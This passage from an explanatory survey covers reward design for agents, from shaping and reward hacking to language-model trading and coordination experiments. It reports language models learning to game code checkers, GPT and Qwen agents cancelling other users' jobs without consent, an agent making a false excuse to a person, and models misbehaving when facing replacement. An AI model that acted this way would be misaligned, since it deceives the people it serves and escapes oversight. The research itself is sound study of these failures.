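- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when a coin toss may replace either of them with the same C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
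- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on that step but not on the histories.

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic conditions for a cardinal utility function, here over whole histories. The fifth allows the designer to split that utility into rewards for single steps:

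u(step t, then history h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference meets all five conditions exactly when some reward r and discount γ represent it in this way.

Suppose a composer wants a drummer to strike a different beat in the second bar than in the first. If there were only one bar, she would be indifferent between a stroke on beat one and a stroke on beat two. The fifth condition requires her to remain indifferent whatever came before, but after a first bar with a stroke on beat one, she prefers beat two. No reward that depends only on the current bar can express this preference. The composer can easily fix this by letting the reward depend on the previous bar as well.

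Aims that limit an average are harder to repair, because they can violate independence. Suppose a drone operator wants as many deliveries as possible with an average of at most one noise complaint a day. A fast route brings 10 deliveries and 2 complaints a day, and a slow route brings 6 deliveries and 1 complaint. The operator prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose bad weather grounds the drone on half the days. The fast route then averages 5 deliveries and 1 complaint a day, and the slow route averages 3 deliveries and half a complaint, so the operator prefers the fast route.

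A reward of 1 per delivery minus a fixed penalty per complaint can't reproduce this switch. The slow route scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 4, and it then scores higher in bad weather too. The operator could instead change the penalty with the weather.

Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for constructing the reward from a preference that meets the conditions. The procedure requires a designer who can compare gambles over histories consistently. A composer who recognises a good rhythm only when she hears one would find this hard.

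### A different reward for a limited agent

Even a designer who can write down her aim exactly may do better by training an agent on something else. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, separate the reward function that evaluates an agent's behaviour from the one that guides it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward for an agent as

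r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history that results when the agent learns from r, and F is the designer's score for that history. They present F as evolutionary fitness, but it can be any score.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, give a clear example. A simulated bird hunts worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan far ahead, but it can't see a worm until it is standing on it and doesn't remember which corridors it has just searched. Sorg and colleagues looked for the best reward of the form

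β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term pays the bird for doing things it hasn't done there recently.

| Bird | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward (β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0) | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random moves | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best reward found (β₁ = 0.147, β₂ = 0.989) | 0.0745 | 13 |
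| Bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird rewarded only for worms did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward led the bird to move round the corridors, which partly made up for its lack of memory.

In another experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A reward different from the designer's helped most at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all or to one that could plan the eight steps the longest trip required. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward other than the designer's.

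The best reward therefore depends on the agent's weaknesses, so a designer who improves the agent should reconsider the reward. Under the reward in the table, eating a worm adds about a seventh as much as taking a step that is new enough. A bird with better memory and planning might get more reward by wandering than by eating.

Singh and colleagues had found a similar effect in a world with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose only when the agent ate, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every one that beat the best reward based on eating alone penalised thirst, although drinking added nothing to fitness directly. The best penalty was small, at 0.04. Under some rewards that gave drinking more weight, the agent stayed free of thirst for much longer but ate less.

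The difference reward also makes learning easier, but it is a safer change than a novelty bonus, which may not stay aligned with G as the difference reward does.

### Shaping without moving the equilibria

A designer can also add hints to a reward without changing the game's equilibria. In potential-based shaping, she gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential, which is her guess at how promising the state is. An agent that moves from s to s′ receives an extra reward of

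F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Over a whole run that starts in state s₀, these extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on where the run began. Shaping therefore changes an agent's total reward by the same amount for every strategy, whatever the other agents do. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) prove in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that a best reply before shaping remains a best reply afterwards, so the Nash equilibria stay the same.

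Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game for two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one, where the agents get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. The equilibria are the safe branch and the two ways of matching. They repeated each version 100 times.

| Extra reward | Result |
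|---|---|
| None | agents matched 72 per cent of the time |
| Potentials that favour matching | agents always matched |
| Potentials that favour a mismatch | agents took the safe branch |
| Plain bonuses, including 30 for a mismatch | agents mismatched |

Even misleading potentials could not make the agents settle on a mismatch, although they did steer them away from the best result. Plain bonuses could make a mismatch stable. With a bonus of 30, a mismatch was worth 20 and a match 10, so the mismatch became a new equilibrium.

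### Teams with preferences of their own

Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, changed rewards more freely. They were interested in teams whose members have their own ideas about how to do a shared task, such as musicians who play for one audience but differ in taste. Agent k's reward is

αₖ × shared reward + (1 − αₖ) × agent k's own preference

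The best joint action remains an equilibrium as long as every αₖ is high enough. If an agent would gain d in its own preference by deviating and lower the shared reward by e, its αₖ must exceed d/(d + e). When the drummers prefer beat one, a drummer in an interlocking pattern who switches from beat two to beat one gains 1 in enjoyment and lowers G by 1, so the threshold is 1/2.

This analysis suggests that individual preferences can at best do no harm, but they helped in two experiments. In the first, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10 × 10 grid. The best mixture gave the shared reward a weight of only 0.09 to 0.35, depending on the predator. The team caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half as many as the strongest baseline took. In the second, four agents each played one note, and only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations were valid chords. The best mixture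 scored more than three times as high as the shared reward alone.

The predators' preferences may have worked as advice on how to hunt, because Durugkar and colleagues derived them from four existing ways of playing, three of which could catch the prey, and the shared reward arrived only at the end of a hunt. But giving individual preferences some weight helped even when an agent preferred random moves, which advice can't explain. The size of the gains is also uncertain, because Durugkar and colleagues picked the best of 34 mixtures in one task and 29 in the other, and the best of many noisy trials tends to look better than it is. They don't resolve the gap between their theory and their experiments. A later paper, *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derives conditions under which differences between agents' preferences can improve a team.

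### Automatic search for rewards

Singh and colleagues tried every reward on a list, which is practical only for small problems. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh instead adjusted the reward step by step while the agent was running. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), a later method, from 2019, built rewards from the points in a game and tuned them with an evolutionary algorithm.

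In *GOV-REK*, Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann (2024) search for patterns of extra reward for teams, laid across the map or the table of joint actions. They train agents briefly on many patterns, discard the worst, and give the rest three times as much training in the next round. They also scale the extra rewards down and treat this as enough to meet the condition for potential-based shaping, but scaling a reward doesn't turn it into a difference between potentials. Devlin and Kudenko's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the rewards their search finds, though those rewards may still be useful.

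Language models can now supply the reward as well. *Motif* (2023) takes intrinsic rewards from AI feedback, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) lists a language-model judge among the usual ways to score answers in training. A language model can also write a reward function as code, which the designer can test like any other candidate. All these searches still need a score to rank candidates. If that score omits part of the designer's aim, a better search will find rewards that exploit the omission more fully.

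### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor results by the designer's true standard. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected totals of two reward functions, and let a policy be a rule for choosing actions. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

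J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, a change of policy can improve one total while lowering the other.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the pair formed by this reward and the owner's own values is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic than the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the other two. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no set of rooms is better than another by the reward and worse for the owner.

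That holds only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Suppose instead that it can clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 on average and is worth 1.9. The pair is now hackable, because switching from the second policy to the first raises the reward but leaves the owner worse off. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant.

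Potential-based shaping passes this test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The difference reward passes only while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, because it then ranks one agent's policies as G does. If the others change too, an agent's difference reward can rise while G falls.

The definition is strict because a reward counts as hackable if even one bad exchange exists. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability doesn't show whether the policy an agent learns will be good or bad. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to a designer's decision. Under this test, a reward that correlates with the true one under some baseline behaviour is hackable if optimising it gives a worse true result than the baseline. In one traffic simulation, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic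 on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them stood still. By the true reward, this was worse than ordinary human driving.

Reward hacking is common in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study that built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five. They also describe cases in which the true reward rose with the imperfect one for a while and then collapsed, so good early results are weak evidence that a reward is safe.

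### Language models that cheat on tests

Developers train many language models with a program that checks each answer and returns the reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests what happens when a model can pass the check without solving the problem. The task is a number puzzle. The model earns the reward if the tests pass, and the researchers also record whether the answer is correct. The models first learn from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning.

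Ways of cheating that the models learned on the puzzle carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model specialised in code, rose from 0.04 before any of this training to 0.41 after it. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.03 after the worked examples to 0.17 after reinforcement learning on the puzzle.

Studies like this depend on a second, more reliable check that plays no part in the reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained its source models on 1,461 programming tasks with a lenient checker and used a strict one only for auditing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a task where the true reward of every answer is known exactly. Replacing the exact reward with a checker that was too lenient lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, and the drop was statistically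 significant in most.

Training a model to have a good character doesn't seem to be enough to prevent reward hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) took character-trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b and rewarded them in coding environments where hacking was possible. The models still learned to hack, as measured on tasks whose checks contradicted the instructions, so that only a model that cheated could pass.

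Some of these errors are hard to correct during training because, according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the information available then is sometimes not enough to tell a correct answer from a hacked one. The paper also cites evidence that models which learn to hack may go on to tamper with their rewards or misbehave more widely.

### Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

A program can also fail its designer when the reward has no loophole. Suppose a drumming program earns a reward of 1 for filling an empty beat, and its training partners always leave beat three empty. "Fill the gap" and "strike beat three" then earn the same reward throughout training, so the program has no reason to learn one rather than the other. If it learns the second, it will keep striking beat three when new partners leave beat two empty, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

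The finished program doesn't include the reward function, so after training the composer can delete it and the drummer will play as before. *Reward Function Design* explains how a gap can open between the reward and what an agent that plans ahead pursues. Such an agent generally judges its plans with a learned value function, which estimates future reward. Training makes these estimates approximate the reward, but they diverge from it in situations unlike those in training.

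The opposing view is that training pushes agents towards the reward itself. If the composer adds bars with different gaps, a program that always strikes beat three loses reward, and further training will correct it. In a fixed environment, a simple Q-learner that keeps trying every action in every situation eventually learns the right estimates, leaving no mismatch with the reward. Bowling and colleagues quote a broader claim from 2021, "reward is enough", that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. That claim doesn't establish what a particular program has learned to pursue.

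The results of *Countdown-Code* fit two explanations. Models that cheat on unfamiliar programming tasks may have learned to seek whatever the checker rewards, or they may have learned only a habit of exploiting tests. A task where exploiting the test lowers the reward would help distinguish between these explanations.

Both views predict much the same behaviour in situations that training has covered well. Agents in a group are more likely to encounter other situations, because each agent's surroundings include the other agents. A drummer trained with one set of partners faces a new situation whenever a partner learns, breaks down or leaves.

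### The same problems with predetermined aims

When the agents' aims are predetermined, the designer sets a payment rule instead of a reward, and agents can game that too. The simulated monitor reposted old news because it was paid per report. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. The universities already wanted prestige, and somebody chose selectivity as a measure of quality. The designer still has to write down the system objective and may leave something out.

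The designer of an exchange doesn't have to write down the trader's aim, so she can't write it wrongly, but she can still misjudge it. For example, a planner that assumes the wrong form for people's costs will set the wrong incentives. Utility theory may also fit people badly, because experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others show that human behaviour departs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. A trader who violates these conditions has no utility function of the usual kind to discover.

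Sorg and colleagues made up for the bird's poor planning by giving it a different aim. An exchange can't do that for a trader, but it can make good choices easier to find. A second-price auction, for example, makes a bidder's true value her best bid. The trader doesn't have to value the payments for themselves, as long as they buy something she already wants.

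## Cases that fit both descriptions

A human trader brings her aim to the exchange, and a programmed drummer gets its aim from whoever wrote its reward. Many agents now in use fall somewhere between them. A bank may train the program that trades for it, and a shopper may give instructions to a language model that somebody else trained. Three questions help to place such an agent:

- Can this designer rewrite the function that the agent acts on?
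- Does the agent have aims apart from those the designer gave it?
- Does the agent know things that the designer doesn't?

The answers are no, yes and yes for an exchange and a human trader. They are yes, no and no for a composer and a programmed drummer, if training worked as intended. Drummers with their own tastes are like the trader, although the composer can pay them to play differently.

### A trading program and its two designers

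A firm that trains a trading program chooses the program's reward, while the exchange has to take that reward as given. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) shows how much the firm's choice can matter to whoever runs the market.

In one simulation, two oil refineries earn $0.20 on each litre of fuel before any pollution charge. For the same output, one emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the other. If pollution is free, both run at full capacity and emit 302,664 tons a day. A charge of $190 a ton cuts this to 28,682 tons, but an authority may not know what charge to set. It can instead cap emissions and sell permits. In the simulation, the cap is 15,000 tons, and the authority sells that many permits in five lots of 3,000, each by second-price auction.

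Suppose each refinery bids exactly what the next lot would add to its profit. With the first lot, the cleaner refinery could make 42 million litres, worth $8.4 million, and the dirtier one 31 million litres, worth $6.1 million. The cleaner refinery wins and pays $6.1 million. Over all five lots, the two refineries pay a total of $11.2 million, or about $747 a permit, and keep profits of $3.1 million and $5.3 million.

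Ng and colleagues then had two Q-learners place the bids. The programs had access to the number of permits each refinery held, but they couldn't communicate. Only the reward changed from one run to the next. In the table, V is what a lot is worth to the winner and b is the loser's bid, which the winner pays.

| Reward | Winner receives | Loser receives | Average permit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | V − b | 0 | about $100 |
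| Joint profit | V − b | V − b | $0 |
| Own profit minus the rival's | V − b | −(V − b) | around $550 |

The reward formulas explain much of the difference. Under joint profit, each dollar the loser bids lowers its reward by a dollar, so it should bid nothing. When the rival's profit counts against it, each dollar it bids raises its reward by a dollar, so it should bid as high as it can without winning. Under own profit, the losing bid doesn't affect the loser's reward for that lot, but it can affect later lots. The low price suggests that these programs learned to compete less with each other, as the learning sellers did.

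The authority kept emissions under its cap in every run. The refineries also earned about $19.5 million before paying for permits in every run, which is the most that five such lots can yield. The authority collected $11.2 million of that under honest bidding, about $1.5 million when each refinery pursued its own profit, and nothing when they pursued joint profit. The lost revenue doesn't matter to an authority that cares only about emissions, but one that hoped to learn what the right to pollute is worth can't learn it from a price of zero. Ng and colleagues used the same random seed for all three runs, so the $100 and $550 might have been different with another seed.

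A company that owned both refineries would have a reason to reward its programs for joint profit. The authority couldn't change that reward, but it could set a minimum price or forbid one owner from controlling both bidders.

The exchange has some influence on what a profit-seeking program learns. Chen and colleagues, who want researchers to design whole markets, point out that under continuous trading the prices of related assets briefly stop moving together. The fastest trader profits from the gap, so rewarding a program for profit also rewards it for being faster. The firm chooses profit as the reward, and the exchange's rules determine what earns a profit. These choices are separate, though, as the refineries' programs behaved quite differently under three rewards while the auction rules stayed the same.

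### An agent that trades for its owner

A person who uses a language model to trade for her usually can't retrain it, but she can tell it what she wants. Her preferences are predetermined, and the model acts on a brief description of them.

For an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents representing the employees then haggled in the company's messaging system without consulting them. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

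The agents followed some instructions enthusiastically. One bargained throughout as a cowboy down on his luck. Another, whose owner had told it to buy itself a gift, bought 19 ping-pong balls. Without that instruction, the purchase might look like an aim of the agent's own.

Instructions about how to bargain made little difference to the results. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for the asking prices, the difference was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either.

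The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic secretly ran three more markets alongside the real one, and in two of them each person's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. Even so, of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

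So the owner could change how her agent talked, but a choice Anthropic made had more effect on the prices she got. She probably would not have noticed that her agent was weak, because owners rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel, in which employees at six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. Each participant talked to Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this result surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

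On the figures that Chen and colleagues cite, that weak grasp of people's tastes accounts for about 0.29 of the 0.34 gap between the 0.55 that participants' books scored and the attainable 0.89. Everything else, including any mistakes in the bargaining, accounts for only about 0.05.

The owners would gladly have said more about their tastes, but the agents asked too little. A longer interview might have helped more than a better negotiator. Even a good account of someone's tastes can omit an important fact. For example, one Project Deal participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

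Training can also give an agent habits that neither its owner nor the marketplace's designer asked for. One agent in Project Deal, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and blamed a move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online. Marketplace designers have to allow for such habits as well as for the owners' wishes.

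### One agent for each user or one for all

When several people share a resource, a designer can give each of them an agent or have one agent serve everybody. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios with up to five models. The users had their own requests and no built-in common goal, but sensible compromises were possible.

In the API key setting, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared token budget. In one scenario, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens but had 100 million. In the merge queue, four programmers wanted their bug fixes in the next release, but the shared machines couldn't test them all in time. In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full, so each booking meant moving somebody else's.

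The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. The separate agents could message one another. The figures for the API key and the merge queue are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | One agent for all | One agent each |
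|---|---|---|
| API key | 64, 32 | 30, 12 |
| Merge queue | 92, 93 | 81, 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3, 74.2 | 70.5, 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as a team did.

Much of the evidence suggests that these gaps came from ordinary failures, such as agents not reading their messages, more than from the users' conflicting aims. In the personal-assistant setting, the agent that placed the order or booking had been sent the special request in 94 to 99 per cent of runs, but the message had reached its context, the text it was working from, in only 47 to 67 per cent. Payments would have done little for an agent that hadn't read the message. Paliskara and colleagues reran the Claude teams' failed attempts with a check that blocked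 the checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus then honoured the request in 73 per cent of the reruns and Sonnet in 62 per cent, compared with 46 and 30 per cent in reruns without the check.

Separate agents also left work undone. As API key teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Sonnet agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the clinic, patients sometimes supplied the facts about their condition over several calls. In 80 per cent of the cases where an Opus team missed the deadline for such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Three extra instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the Opus teams' overall success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. A single agent without those instructions achieved 84.3 per cent.

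Paliskara and colleagues don't fully separate the effect of different aims from the effect of scattered information, because the single agent has everyone's requests and everything anyone has said. A team whose members each served all the users but saw only part of the information would help to distinguish the two. The merge queue results suggest that separate agents can coordinate once they have a common ranking, even though each still acts for its own user. A single agent put at least 97 per cent of pairs of fixes in the true order of importance, compared with 19 to 49 per cent for the teams. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's priorities and added a lead agent that dropped the least important fix, the teams reached 97 per cent of the best value. Opus teams did about as well without the lead.

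A common ranking doesn't remove the conflict between users, because someone has to decide whose work matters most. In the API key setting, agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a designer who looked only at the total value would have approved of it.

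A single agent has to make the same trade-offs inside one set of instructions. The experimenters gave each job a value and had the users convey its importance through deadlines and consequences. Real users who knew that one agent was comparing their requests would have a reason to exaggerate, which is the problem VCG payments address. Using one agent for everyone removes bargaining between agents, but the users' aims are still predetermined.

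The operator of a shared resource may also be unable to instruct everyone's agents. Paliskara and colleagues warn against assuming that shared workspaces have a team lead or common guidance. A check built into the booking system is available in more cases because it works no matter who wrote the agent's instructions.

### A team built by one designer

A developer who builds a team of language-model agents seems to be in the composer's position. She can give them one goal and a clear chain of command, which should help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with peers that have their own goals.

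*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a position paper from January 2026, argues that even such a team resembles an employer and her workers. The principal in this case is a supervising agent that delegates work to others. The argument runs as follows:

1. The supervisor divides a task among other agents and combines their answers into one result.
2. Those agents have information that the supervisor lacks. Each has read different material, its internal parameters are very hard to interpret, and its explanation of a decision may omit the reasoning that led to it.
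3. Checking all this is costly, so the supervisor has to rely partly on the agents' reports.
4. The agents may have aims that conflict with the task. The paper cites simulated tests in which models facing replacement misbehaved, and argues that models can acquire goals nobody gave them.
5. An agent with private information and a conflicting aim may do best by withholding or distorting what it knows.

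Agency loss is the gap between what the principal wanted and what she gets, and economists distinguish two sources of it. Moral hazard arises when the principal can't see what an agent does, such as how hard an employee works. Adverse selection arises when she can't see what kind of agent she is dealing with, as when a buyer can't tell a sound used car from a defective one. The paper recommends better monitoring or feedback based on outcomes for moral hazard, and tests that can tell robust from superficial alignment for adverse selection.

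To illustrate moral hazard, the paper describes a gold mine whose owner can't see whether a miner works hard. The miner finds gold worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one-third to two-thirds. With a fixed wage the miner does little, and the owner expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, working hard earns the miner an extra $33 on average, so he will do it if the effort costs him no more than that. The owner then expects 2/3 × $1,900 + 1/3 × $500, or about $1,433.

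A company that trained a model and still controls it can retrain its agents, which a mine owner can't do to a miner. If an agent puts too little effort into its part of the task, the company can change the agent's reward instead of paying a bonus. But the company has to find the fault first, and an agent that distorts its reports also distorts the evidence on which retraining would depend. Even after retraining, the agent may still learn a goal that differs from its reward. Many developers rent a model from another company, so they can change the instructions but not the model's parameters. A supervising agent in the middle of a task can't retrain the other agents.

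The premise about conflicting aims is the weakest, because the paper supports it largely with tests that put a model under threat or in a conflict over goals. An agent that summarises documents for a supervisor may never face either. The argument depends on this premise, since the paper accepts that private information does no harm when everyone's incentives are aligned and the agents report truthfully. The personal-assistant experiments suggest that it can do harm even then, because an accurate message could fail to affect the outcome if the agent placed the order before reading it. A developer who treated every such failure as agency loss would look for a hidden motive instead of improving the message system.

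Bonuses are also harder to apply to language models than monitoring is. The miner works for the bonus because he wants money. To motivate an agent with a covert aim in the same way, the designer would have to know that aim and be willing to serve it. Monitoring and tests don't require her to offer the agent anything, so they are the more useful parts of the theory for a team like this.

### Whether the distinction describes agents

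The three questions have different answers for different designers of the same system. The refinery's bidding program has a designed reward from its owner's point of view and a predetermined utility function from the authority's. Whether a function is predetermined therefore depends on the designer, and it can change over time. A developer who plans to retrain a model next month must still take it as given today.

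The agent's own nature affects how much a designer gains from being able to rewrite the function. If the agent has picked up other aims, or knows things the designer can't check, a new reward may not produce the behaviour she wants, and she may also need to monitor the agent.

| Agent and designer | Can the designer rewrite its function? | Does it have other aims? | Does it know things the designer doesn't? |
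|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program and its firm | Yes | Only if training went wrong | Possibly |
| Trading program and the exchange | No | Yes, the firm's | Yes |
| Owner's agent and the owner | In part, through instructions | Habits from training | Yes, about the bargaining |
| Owner's agent and the marketplace | No | Yes, the owner's | Yes |
| One agent per user and the resource's operator | Only if she can instruct them all | Yes, the users' | Yes |
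| Team of agents and the company that trained the model | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Team of agents and a developer who rents the model | In part, through instructions | Disputed | Yes |
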